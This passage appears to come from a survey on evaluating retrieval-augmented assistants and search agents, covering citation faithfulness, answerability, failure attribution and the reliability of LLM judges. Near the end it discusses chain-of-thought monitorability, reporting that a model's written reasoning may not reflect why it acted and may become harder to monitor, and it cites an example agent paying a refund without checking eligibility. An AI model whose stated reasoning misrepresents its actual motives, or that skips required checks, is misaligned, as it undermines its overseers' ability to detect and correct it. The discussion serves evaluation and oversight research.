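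Abbas and colleagues argue that support checks inherently cannot detect this failure. Their argument holds for ordinary documents, where the model's memory and the passage agree and the citation is correct. It explains their measurement less well, because the edited passages contradicted the claims. A careful reader would have noticed the wrong year, so the result mainly shows that the classifiers were weak.

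To find out whether citations are faithful, a tester has to change the documents and run the assistant again. *ProvenAI* (2026) removes one document at a time and checks whether the answer or its citations change. Removing a document is a weaker test than editing it, since the model may get the same answer from another passage or from memory. Both tests take extra runs, so most teams can reserve them for cases where it matters where a claim came from.

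### Can the documents answer the question?

When the collection doesn't contain the answer, the assistant should usually say so. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the retrieved context as sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible, definite answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to determine which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it also includes a passage about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille.

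Labelling sufficiency requires only the question and the passages, not an answer key. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Sufficient context can still be wrong. For example, last year's policy is sufficient to support the answer "14 days" even if the policy has since changed.

Joren and colleagues found that the leading models of 2024 gave correct answers in 35% to 62% of cases with insufficient context. The models probably answered most of these from memory, but some were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time, and in others the model combined a partial clue with something it knew. Retrieval also made models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without documents but 52% with them.

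More recent tests have found the same problem, though mostly in small models or particular products:

- *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) told 12 models of up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. They still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of 300 such cases, and they refused up to 29.7% of 300 cases with sufficient documents.
- *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) asked complete systems questions whose answers were definitely not in their collections. The systems answered between 16.7% and 98.1% of them, and even a correct answer counted as a violation because it could not have come from the documents.

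Both tests needed only the replies, because their designers knew in advance which questions the assistant should refuse. Checking the answers is therefore enough for this purpose if the test set includes both questions the assistant should refuse and questions it should answer. Without answerable questions, an assistant that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

In live use, nobody has labelled the questions, so checking whether the passages are sufficient is more useful. But an assistant that refuses whenever this check fails will also withhold many correct answers. Joren and colleagues combined the result of the check with the model's own confidence, which raised the share of correct answers among those the assistant gave by 2% to 10%. Some questions need finer grading because the documents cover only part of the answer. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies these cases,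 in which the assistant should answer the part that is covered and decline the rest.

### May this user see every document?

Suppose the shop's collection also contains an internal memo on detecting refund fraud. The retriever fetches it for a customer's question, and the generator gives a correct answer that doesn't mention it. The answer passes a check, but the memo's text is now in the prompt and perhaps the logs, and the assistant may reveal it when the customer asks another question.

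The list of retrieved documents reveals this failure. AuditKIT compares that list with the user's access rights, without an LLM judge. A better safeguard is to make the retriever search only the documents the user may see. The check then tests that filter, and it takes so little effort that there is hardly any reason to omit it.

### Which component needs repair?

In the invented test, a perfect generator would correctly answer all 70 questions that came with evidence, which would raise accuracy to 82% when added to the 12 answered correctly from memory. A perfect retriever would supply evidence for all 100 questions, and the generator would answer 90 of them correctly at its present success rate. Improving the retriever could therefore help more, but a developer who knows only that accuracy is 75% can't work this out. Cheng and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and users of language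 models, and the experts among them described the same difficulty in telling whether retrieval or generation had caused a wrong answer.

Leung and colleagues built a classifier for this purpose. It starts with the wrong answers and works backwards:

1. If the generator had enough of the relevant passages, blame the generator.
2. If the retriever found relevant passages but the reranker dropped them, blame the reranker.
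3. If the key concepts of the question are missing from the indexed passages, blame the indexing.
4. Otherwise, blame the retriever.

They applied it to 3,108 questions on finance, law and medicine, 832 of which their assistant had answered incorrectly. It attributed 28.7% of the errors to indexing, 31.5% to retrieval, 7.1% to reranking and 32.7% to generation. In one indexing error, the software had cut off the sentence that said a travel company had introduced an online booking platform. The rest of the passage mentioned only "this user-friendly platform", so the assistant replied that the platform was not specified.

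Leung and colleagues then changed the indexing to split the text by sentence and passed more passages to the generator. Accuracy rose from 73.3% to 82.8%. Errors from the first three stages fell from 560 to 246, but generation errors rose from 272 to 288.

The classifier was often wrong about individual answers, choosing the same stage as human labellers for only 57.8% of 377 errors. It attributed 122 of these errors to the generator, while the labellers attributed 93 to it. In both sets of labels, most errors began before generation, which was enough to direct the repairs. The study did not compare this approach with trying several common fixes and keeping those that raise accuracy, so the benefit of the diagnosis itself remains uncertain.

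### When the answer is enough

Checking answers is enough when someone only has to choose between complete systems and the test resembles real use. Maiztegui and colleagues compared 24 combinations of language models and embedding models this way. Each combination answered 3,000 questions, including some that the documents could not answer, and an LLM judge compared the replies with expected answers. The judge found failures in 21,633 of the 72,000 runs, about 30%. A buyer could pick the combination with the fewest failures without calculating recall.

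The same is true of an assistant that answers staff questions from one company handbook, provided that:

- the test has a reliable answer key, which someone updates with the handbook;
- the model does badly on the test without the handbook;
- the test includes questions that the handbook does not answer;
- all staff may read the whole handbook, and they do not depend on citations.

Retrieval metrics would then add little until accuracy proved too low and someone had to find out why. They also require a person or a program to mark the relevant passages for every test question, and this may have to be repeated whenever the indexing changes. Inspecting the passages only for wrong answers, as Leung and colleagues did, reduces this work. This is enough to guide repairs, but it would miss the 12 correct answers from memory in the invented test.

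If one of these conditions fails, a small addition may be enough. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, suggests that tests of retrieval-based systems include, at minimum, questions with labelled source documents, recall@k or reciprocal rank, checks that citations exist and support the answer, and both answerable and unanswerable questions. Teams should run these tests after every change, including changes to the prompt. When Commey added general-purpose rules to the prompt of Qwen 2.5 7B, only 9 of 30 replies passed a check of their citations and content, down from 26.

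## What do the trajectories of search agents show that their answers do not?

A search agent decides what to search for, reads the results, and then either searches again or answers. One test question asks for a bird, but the agent must first identify a state, Idaho, from clues such as the height of its capitol, its population growth and the year its governor married.

Repeated search creates new ways to fail. Each query depends on how the agent interpreted earlier results, so one misread clue can misdirect every later search. The agent may stop before it has the evidence it needs or keep searching long after it stops helping. It also has to carry facts from one step to the next and combine them correctly at the end. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that a score for the final answer does not show how often the system searched,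 when it stopped or which steps it needed.

### Six agents on BrowseComp-Plus

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) compared six open-weight agents on BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People labelled the relevant documents for each question. Each question has on average 6.1 documents that contain evidence, and 2.9 of these are "gold", meaning their content is enough to derive the answer.

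All six agents used the same harness and retriever. One tool returned excerpts from the five best matches for a query, and another opened a full document. Because the collection and labels are fixed, code can calculate recall after every search. Only the final answer needed an LLM judge. Gold recall in this table is the average share of a question's gold documents that the agent found:

| Agent | Accuracy | Gold recall | Median searches | Runs without an answer |
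|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 | 9.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 | 1.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 | 38.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 | 12.8% |

The most accurate of the six agents searched the least, and the least accurate searched the most. Accuracy correlated almost perfectly with cumulative recall, the share of all evidence documents found within 25 searches (r = 0.99), but only weakly with the length of the final context (r = 0.16). Six agents are very few for a correlation, although the correlation with recall stayed at 0.96 or above when Liu and Zhu resampled the questions and left out each agent in turn. Every agent used the same retriever, so the 27-point spread in gold recall must come from how the agents searched.

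### Retrieval gaps and utilization gaps

Liu and Zhu divide failed runs into retrieval gaps, where the agent found no gold document, and utilization gaps, where it found at least one and still failed. Better queries should help with retrieval gaps, and better checking of the evidence should help with utilization gaps. They count runs that end without an answer as failures and classify them the same way.

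Retrieval gaps made up between 51.6% and 64.1% of failures for five agents, and 48.0% for Kimi K2.6. Kimi and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within a point of each other, but Liu and Zhu conclude that they need opposite repairs. The contrast is slight across all failures, where utilization gaps make up 52.0% of Kimi's and at most 48.4% of DeepSeek's. It is much clearer among runs that gave a wrong answer, where they account for about 76% of Kimi's errors and at most half of DeepSeek's.

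Better checking would fix only some of Kimi's failures, so a developer would also need to improve its searching. More than half of the failures were runs that never gave an answer, and the published percentages imply that about two thirds of those runs had found no gold document.

Retrieval gaps and utilization gaps also each include different faults. In 55% to 67% of each agent's retrieval gaps, the agent found no evidence documents, so it needed a new idea about where to look. In the rest, it reached the right topic but missed the gold documents, so it needed a more precise query. In 71.4% of Kimi's utilization gaps, it had found every gold document. In 43.2% of gpt-oss-120b's utilization gaps, it had found only some of them, and many of these cases may be retrieval failures.

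Some utilization gaps might also be grading errors. Based on string similarity, Liu and Zhu estimate that up to 19.9% of an agent's wrong answers differ from the answer key only in wording or format. That estimate is probably too high, because string similarity would also count a wrong year, such as "1987" when the key is "1988".

### Agents compared on the same question

Liu and Zhu tested whether recall tracks accuracy only because stronger models are better at everything. They looked at 366 questions for which some agents found a gold document and others did not. Agents that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that did not.

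This rules out question difficulty as the explanation. It also suggests that these agents, unlike the assistant in the *RAG-X* test, rarely answered from memory. It does not fully separate search ability from prior knowledge, because a model that can already guess the answer can write a better query. Differences in recall accounted for 56% to 60% of each stronger agent's advantage over gpt-oss-120b, so other abilities account for a substantial part.

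A second check used 200 questions from BrowseComp, an earlier benchmark, with live web search. Web pages have no relevance labels, so an LLM judge decided whether each agent had gathered enough facts to answer. Accuracy again correlated strongly with this judgement (r = 0.99) and only weakly with the number of tool calls (r = 0.12). The check covered only four agents, so it mainly shows that the pattern isn't limited to one collection of documents. GLM 5.1 again scored highest, at 64.0%, with the fewest calls.

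### Were the extra searches wasted?

Between 77.5% and 93.6% of searches, depending on the agent, found no new evidence document. Failed runs were about two to three times as long as successful ones, but on average they found their last new piece of evidence only 0.6 to 6.7 searches later. Liu and Zhu call the searches after that point a "wasted tail".

Some of these apparently wasted searches were useful. Kimi K2.6 solved the Idaho question by going through candidate states and checking each against the clues. A search that rules out Texas probably finds no document labelled as evidence for Idaho, but it is part of a method that worked. GLM 5.1 used almost the same number of searches on this question, so a count of searches would not distinguish the two runs, but it settled early on a region of India and answered with a Himalayan bird.

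On the same question, agents that answered correctly made 14 fewer searches on average than those that answered incorrectly. This does not show that long searches cause failure, because an agent may keep searching when it has found nothing. Liu and Zhu estimate that a limit of 20 searches would preserve 86% to 92% of each agent's accuracy. This is an upper bound because it assumes that an agent stopped early would give the same answer as it did after the full run.

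### SearchAtlas: a trajectory as a graph of evidence

Recall measures what an agent found, but not how the agent used it. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li et al., 2026) traces that use by turning each trajectory into a graph. The nodes are the question, every query with its results, the model's prior knowledge and the final answer. An arrow runs from each node to any node it visibly contributed to. For example, if one search returns a list of states with tall capitols and the agent next searches for Idaho's population, an arrow runs from the first query to the second.

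Code extracts the queries, results and failed searches. A language model then identifies, one query at a time, which earlier results the query drew on, and the software keeps the smallest set of sources that explains the query. The software links the facts in the final answer to their sources in a similar way. Anything that comes from neither the question nor a search result counts as prior knowledge.

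The graphs matched 100 human-made ones with an average F1 of 0.86, a score that falls if arrows are missing or wrong. F1 was only 0.769 for arrows that show the use of retrieved evidence, which matter most here. Dividing the work into small decisions was essential, because GPT-5.2 scored only 0.072 on a subset when it had to draw the whole graph at once.

Sang and colleagues then calculate three diagnostics, which depend on whether the agent must solve the clues in sequence or can check them separately:

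| Diagnostic | Clues in sequence | Separate clues |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the evidence | share of arrows leading to the answer that lie on the longest path | share of evidence arrows leading to the answer that reach it directly |
| Use of the clues | share of clues addressed on the longest path | share of clues addressed by queries that directly support the answer |
| Reliance on prior knowledge | whether the answer itself uses unsupported knowledge | amount of unsupported knowledge in the supporting queries, per query |

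The combined score puts the three measures on a common scale, adds the first two and subtracts the third. Across 1,350 runs by five agents, it separated each agent's correct runs from its incorrect ones with an average AUROC of 0.840 to 0.856, depending on the question set (random guessing scores 0.5). Simple statistics such as the number of searches and trajectory length scored between 0.54 and 0.78. Some of the figures behind these averages are fragile, and one rests on only three correct runs out of 25.

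With a cut-off, the graph score classified 77.6% of runs correctly, against 73.8% for a GPT-5.2 judge that read the full trajectory. This comparison somewhat favours the graph score, because Sang and colleagues chose the cut-offs using other questions with known results, while the judge had no such examples and was told not to use its own knowledge. The judge's "correct" labels were right more often than the graph score's (83.7% against 73.0%), but the judge missed more than half of the correct runs.

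### Does a predictor of correctness add anything to an answer key?

A high AUROC does not establish that a process score adds information beyond the answers, because even a score that predicted correctness perfectly would give someone with an answer key no new information about which runs succeeded. Prediction is useful when there is no answer key, for example to choose which live answers a person should review. Even then, the score works better for ranking one agent's runs than for deciding whether to trust an answer. On questions with sequential clues, the top-scoring fifth of runs was 94.3% correct for Tongyi DeepResearch, but only 20.0% correct when the same scaffold used Qwen3-32B.

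When the correct answers are known, the process score is most informative where it is high for a wrong answer or low for a correct one. Sang and colleagues audited 100 such cases, 68 of the first kind and 32 of the second. In one of the wrong runs, the agent decided without evidence that the clues pointed to Bruno Mars, then collected facts about him while ignoring those that contradicted the question. The graph was tidy because every search was based on the same mistaken idea. A high score therefore shows that the evidence is well organised, but not that it supports the right answer.

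Most of the correct runs with low scores involved many near-duplicate searches, and a smaller group relied on prior knowledge. An evaluator could find the duplicates more easily by comparing the queries. Detecting reliance on prior knowledge is more useful, because an answer based on it may become wrong when the facts change. Sang and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would take only correct runs and check whether the low-scoring ones fail more often when the agent tries again or the facts have changed.

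The retrieval and utilization gaps divide failed runs by the cause of failure, which an answer key cannot do. It is reasonable to expect this division to help in practice, but Liu and Zhu did not test whether the repairs they recommend raise accuracy.

### Reports with no single correct answer

Some search agents, often called deep research systems, write long reports with citations. Two good reports on the same question may choose different facts and reach different conclusions, so there is no answer key. Evaluators usually score claims, citations and coverage separately, with definitions like those in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026):

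claim accuracy = claims that outside evidence confirms / all claims

citation support = cited claims that their sources support / all cited claims

coverage = weighted average of the scores on a list of expected points

A report with one true, properly cited sentence would score 100% on the first two metrics. Coverage must therefore be measured too, which requires someone to decide what a report should contain. All three can be outcome-level metrics, since a grader can work from the finished report and look up the sources itself.

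Search agents often cite relevant pages that don't support their claims. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *Cited but Not Verified*. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The true support rates may be somewhat higher, because the software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, including some that the model may not have meant the citation to cover.

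In tests by Onweller and colleagues, more searching made citations less reliable. Raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150 reduced the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. These percentages don't show whether the reports became less useful overall, since a longer report can contain more supported claims even if their share is lower. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) warns that counts of supported citations, by contrast, depend on the report's length.

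*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage using trees of linked topics built from Wikipedia, with each link turned into a point that a report might cover. Breadth is how many of the main directions a report covers, and depth is how far it follows chains of related facts. The coverage score is the geometric mean of the two, so a report needs both to score well. Claude Opus 5 scored highest of 16 agents, with 57.0% (breadth 53.1%, depth 61.9%), followed by Grok 4.5 with 51.0%.

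These numbers are better for comparing agents than for judging a single report. Each task has about 306 expected points, and the agent sees only the question. A reader who wanted a clear two-page report would not need most of them. Experts can write or check the expected points instead, but this takes a lot of their time. DeepResearch Bench II, another test of reports, required more than 400 hours of expert review for its 9,430 points.

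Scores for individual reports can also depend on the judge. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), two LLM judges looked for flaws such as overstated conclusions. They ranked the agents fairly similarly on several kinds of flaw but barely agreed on which individual reports had those flaws (κ of at most 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

### Where did a report's errors come from?

*MiroEval* (2026) scored 13 research systems on the quality of their reports, the accuracy of their claims and their research process. Quality and accuracy often diverged. On text-only tasks, Kimi-K2.5's reports scored 75.7 for quality but 65.4 for accuracy, while Manus's scored 55.4 for quality and 72.6 for accuracy.

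The process score correlated strongly with the combined result (r = 0.88), partly because the process score includes a measure of how well the report matches the research. In the published scores for text-only tasks, the correlation is about 0.86 with that measure and 0.78 without it. MiroMind, the company that created the benchmark, also makes the system that ranked first.

An LLM judge scored how well each report's main conclusions could be traced to the recorded research, and the best system got 63.3 out of 100. Conclusions that could not be traced may have been invented, but they may also come from reasoning that the system did not record. Search records can sometimes explain a claim that lacks a supporting citation. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that chatbots had sometimes retrieved a page that supported such a claim but never cited it.

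Many research systems divide the work between several agents, and an error can enter at any handover. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) locate the error by comparing each agent's output with the input it received. The method distinguishes four faults: the agent invented something, relied on uncited input, dropped the citation, or cited only some of the sources it needed.

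In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the agents that wrote research notes made mistakes in 70.8% of the sampled sentences, compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. But 84.7% of the errors in the final reports came from the orchestrator. A developer who tested each agent separately would probably have worked on the note-writers first. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were fabrications, and the rest were citation errors.

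Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes based on this diagnosis. They told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and gave it excerpts from the sources instead of the researchers' notes. The share of claims with supporting citations rose by 5%, and the reports did not get worse. The gain is modest, and the diagnosis is imperfect, since the method's labels matched people's for only 76% of 50 sentences.

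## How reliable are the graders that read trajectories?

Most process-level scores, like the error labels of Hirsch and colleagues, depend on a grader that makes mistakes, and how many it makes depends on its task. In the kettle shop's late-check run, for example, the agent pays the refund before it checks eligibility. A judge may have to decide whether the run failed, find the step where it went wrong, or name the cause, such as ignoring the policy or never having received it. LLM judges are fairly good at detecting failures but much worse at locating and explaining them.

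### Did the run fail?

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 931 runs by agents that operate Android phones. Two to four people labelled each run a success or a failure. Pairs of labellers agreed 88.4% of the time on average, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Six judging methods, each tried with five language models, matched the final labels in 76.4% to 90.9% of runs.

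The most accurate combination of model and method used the simplest method, which gives the model the task, the list of actions and 48 screenshots from across the run. None of the more elaborate methods was significantly more accurate with any of the five models. Showing the judge more of the process did help. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 83.8% with only the final screenshot and 90.8% with all 48.

Accuracy alone does not show whether a judge tends to reject successful runs or accept failed ones. On one subset of tasks, GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B were each right 88.8% of the time, but GPT-5.2 rejected 24% of the successful runs and Qwen only 6%. Qwen accepted more failures. It tended to overlook conditions in the task, such as a request for the nearest parking lot. Newer models may be more accurate, but a tester still needs to know both error rates.

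### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a judge detects 90% of faulty runs and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound ones. If 5% of an agent's runs are faulty, 1,000 runs would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged runs, about a third, are faulty. In general, if p is the share of faulty runs, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate:

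share of flags that are correct = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

If half the runs in a test set were faulty, 90% of the same judge's flags would be correct. Test sets for judges often contain many failures (47% of the mobile runs failed), so a judge's precision on them can be much higher than its precision on an agent that seldom fails.

Making the judge stricter can lower the share of its rejections that are correct. Wang and colleagues had their six methods vote on each run, using GPT-5-mini as the model. Requiring three votes to accept a run caught about 88% of failures and wrongly rejected about 7% of successes. Requiring five votes raised these figures to about 96% and 33%. If only 5% of runs failed, going from three votes to five would reduce the share of rejections that are correct from about 41% to 13%.

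Whether a third is good enough depends on what happens to flagged runs. A reviewer who reads the 140 flagged runs finds 45 of the 50 faulty ones and skips 860 runs, which is a large saving. A dashboard that reports a 14% fault rate is wrong by a factor of almost three. The tester can correct for this if the error rates are known:

true share = (flagged share − f) / (d − f)

If a judge flags 14% of trajectories, detects 90% of faulty ones and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, the estimated fault rate is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. If the false-alarm rate were 12% instead, the estimate would be only 2.6%. Judges are therefore least useful for measuring rare faults, unless someone has measured their false-alarm rate very precisely.

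### Which step went wrong?

To find a faulty step, a grader must judge each step, not just the whole run. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides human labels for 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs on search, tool-calling and customer-service tasks. A step gets +1 if it is correct and useful, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Later steps that depend on an error also get −1 until the agent corrects it.

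Two experts labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of steps (κ = 0.767). They could see labels from three language models, which may have made them agree more often. When a separate group relabelled 100 runs without seeing the models' labels, it matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps, which is probably closer to how often people would agree unaided.

Fan and colleagues then tested 20 models as judges. For the right-hand column, a judge had to name the first wrong step, or correctly report that there was none.

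| Judge | Steps labelled correctly | First error correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |

The figures in the left-hand column overstate how well the judges perform. According to the published shares, people labelled roughly 63% of all steps as correct, so a judge that approved every step would outscore most of the open models. The two judges that the paper examines in detail approved too many neutral and wrong steps. Neutral steps were the hardest to judge, because it may become clear only later whether a search was useful. Similarly, OSWorld-Pro's judge was much better at recognising a completed subgoal than at recognising progress.

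Averaging step labels can mislead a tester even when every label is correct. The small model Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate of the five agents but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it often stopped early on hard tasks and so had fewer chances to make mistakes.

### Do step scores help to choose between runs?

When an agent attempts a question several times, a judge can pick which answer to use. Fan and colleagues tried this with eight runs per question on GAIA, the test of general assistant work. The table shows how many of the chosen answers were correct when the judge picked answers by its verdict on the result, by the share of steps it rated positive, or by both.

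| Judge | Result only | Steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 37.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 35.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 56.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6% | 54.7% | 58.5% |

Adding the step scores to the verdict helped all five judges. But for the three stronger judges, step scores alone were slightly worse than the verdict alone, so step scores supplement a judgement of the result rather than replace it.

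The gains are also small in absolute terms. All the percentages are multiples of 1/53, which suggests that the test had 53 questions and that the step scores added between one and eight correct answers. Taking the most common of the eight answers, which needs no judge, gave 49.1%. Even with both kinds of evidence, only three of the five judges beat that score. A perfect selector would have reached 77.4%.

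### Where did the run become unrecoverable, and why?

Agents often recover from errors, so the first error in a run is not always the one that matters. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) looked instead for the critical step, the earliest failure from which the agent never recovers. They labelled this step and its cause in 170 failed runs, using nine categories such as misreading a tool's output or departing from the plan. Three people independently labelled 30 runs, and their agreement was high (mean κ = 0.89). Labelling took 20 to 24 minutes per run and 62.5 hours in total.

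Their tool, AgentRx, tries to automate this work:

1. A language model derives constraints from the tool descriptions, the policy if there is one, and the run so far.
2. Code or a language model checks each step against these constraints and logs every violation with its evidence. For example, if an agent reports 11 T-shirt options, a check recounts them in the tool's output.
3. An LLM judge reads the run and the log, then names the critical step and its cause.

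The table compares AgentRx with a plain judge, both using GPT-5. The mixed set covers nine kinds of task from two earlier collections.

| Failed runs | Median steps | Critical step: plain → AgentRx | Cause: plain → AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail | 36 | 29.9% → 42.7% | 30.8% → 47.0% |
| Magentic-One, web and files | 33 | 32.6% → 36.4% | 35.6% → 46.2% |
| Mixed set | 10 | 51.9% → 61.5% | 46.7% → 59.3% |
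| Flash, cloud incidents | 3 | 80.2% → 82.5% | 58.7% → 65.9% |

The log of violations usually helped, but on long runs AgentRx still found the critical step less than half the time. The high scores on Flash are less impressive because there are usually only three steps to choose from. The AgentRx figures are also the best results from several versions of the tool, and the version that was best at finding the step was often not the best at naming the cause. A developer who had to pick one version in advance should expect somewhat lower scores.

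Averages can also hide causes that the judge never recognises. People attributed a third of the τ-bench failures to missing information from the user, the most common cause in the set. In the version with a breakdown by cause, AgentRx identified none of these cases.

Some diagnoses mistake a symptom for the cause of a failure. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent wrongly assumed that a PDF had been downloaded and based the rest of its plan on that assumption. AgentRx attributed the failure to a content filter that blocked the agent much later, but fixing the filter would not have produced the missing file.

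A developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway may not need a grader to identify the exact step where a run failed. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, shortened each run and sent it to a single LLM judge. With GPT-5-mini, the judge came within one step of 66% of the labelled failures in Magentic-One runs and 79% in τ-bench runs, at about a sixth of AgentRx's cost. But this judge can list several suspicious steps, and the measure does not penalise wrong guesses. The test also contained only failed runs, so its detection rates of up to 100% do not measure false alarms.

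### Can a judge find the error without checking anything?

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) audited three benchmarks on which judges must identify the step or agent that caused a failure. They found ways to score well on all three without comparing steps.

The Who&When Pro benchmark creates failures by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt that makes it err at a chosen step. In 311 runs by one agent, the written reasoning almost always stopped after the inserted error. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, therefore identified the error step 99.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, identified it 58.8% of the time.

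Judges trained on these labels learned the same shortcut. Four of them scored at least 99.7%, but the accuracy of these four fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. Two judges without such training lost at most 9 points. The trained judges would have ranked far ahead on a leaderboard, although they would be much less useful on real failures.

Inserted errors are also easier to recognise from their wording. On AFTraj, the second benchmark, a simple word-based classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3%. The classifier did better on inserted errors (65.7% against 48.1%) and far worse on natural ones (20.0% against 54.5%), so the tie depended on the mix of inserted and natural errors. The natural failures came mostly from different kinds of task than the inserted ones, which may explain part of the gap. Mohammadi's step-checking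 judge also did worse on natural failures.

On the third benchmark, Aegis, the choice of metric hid the problem. GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% on micro-F1, which gives partial credit, but blaming every agent in the conversation scored 49.2%. When a judge had to name exactly the right set of agents, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and blaming every agent scored 1.5%.

### Rules that code can check

A check written in code always gives the same verdict on the same trajectory. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) uses such checks to test whether an agent based its answer on the right evidence. A "contract" lists the places the agent must search, the documents the user may see and the dates that count. Code compares the contract with the recorded searches and fetched documents.

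In one case, an agent was asked whether an employee had created a certain page in a company wiki. The agent said no, but it had never fetched the page, which did exist. Two LLM judges scored the answer 0.85 and 0.9 out of 1 because it was fluent and described a thorough search. GroundEval scored the answer 0 and the search 0.273.

The comparison is unfair to the judges because they saw only the question and the agent's reply. It shows what happens when a grader lacks the evidence, but it doesn't show that code is better than a judge with the same record. An answer key would also have caught this error. The coded check is more useful when the agent answers "no" without looking and happens to be right.

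Checks written in code can also be consistently wrong. Flynt drafts each contract from an observed run and has a person review it, so the contract will omit any requirement that never came up in that run unless the reviewer notices. A check that looks only at fetched documents will miss evidence that developers put directly into the prompt. In the mobile study, the hand-written success checks for one benchmark matched the human labels in 94.6% of runs, and most of their errors were rejections of successful runs.

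Rules are easy to code when they concern recorded facts, such as the order of calls, the size of a payment or a user's access rights. Other rules depend on meaning. Code can check whether the kettle shop's agent asked before paying, but not whether "fine, whatever" counts as consent, whether the explanation was clear, or whether an upset customer needed to talk to a person. A shop can sometimes make such a rule checkable by code, for example by requiring the customer to press a confirmation button. It needs a person or an LLM judge to check the rest.

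Generic rules can't replace rules about the task. When Phan and colleagues used only patterns that mark suspicious tool outputs, they flagged 57% of the failed Magentic-One runs and 31% of the failed τ-bench runs. Many failures produce no error message, such as when an agent cancels the wrong order.

### Is the agent's stated reasoning good evidence?

Many trajectories include a chain of thought, the text in which the model works through the task before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, argues that reading this text gives overseers a valuable chance to notice when a model intends to misbehave. It also warns that reading the chain of thought misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may not last.

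The main weakness of these graders is that the text they read may not record why the model acted. A model can reach a decision without writing down the reason, or write a reason that played no part in it. Suppose a refund agent writes "the order qualifies, so I will pay". It could be following a policy it read, guessing from the price, or paying out of a habit of doing so whenever a customer complains, and a grader can't tell which from that sentence alone.

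Written reasoning may also become less informative. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening in the institute's tests of models before release. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some of this is happening faster than they had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better pretraining to better unwritten reasoning, and finds that later training can make models better at controlling what they write. These abilities are imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would work, but OpenAI expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

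Judges rely heavily on the reasoning written in a trajectory. When Xu and Gao removed the reasoning from the Who&When Pro runs, the accuracy of three untrained judges fell by 42 to 46 points. Part of that drop may be specific to the benchmark, because its inserted errors appeared mainly in the reasoning. Scores based on written reasoning, such as TRACE's hallucination rate, can also change when a new model writes less, even if it makes the same tool calls.

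Tool calls and state changes are firmer evidence than the agent's written reasoning. If the log contains no eligibility check, the agent did not use that tool, whatever it wrote. The payments table shows whether the money moved. Neither reveals why the agent acted, so written reasoning is still useful for suggesting explanations to test. If the agent writes that it is skipping the check to save time, the developer has a good lead. But the absence of such a sentence is weak evidence that the agent behaved well, and developers should not score it as proof.

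### Validating a process grader

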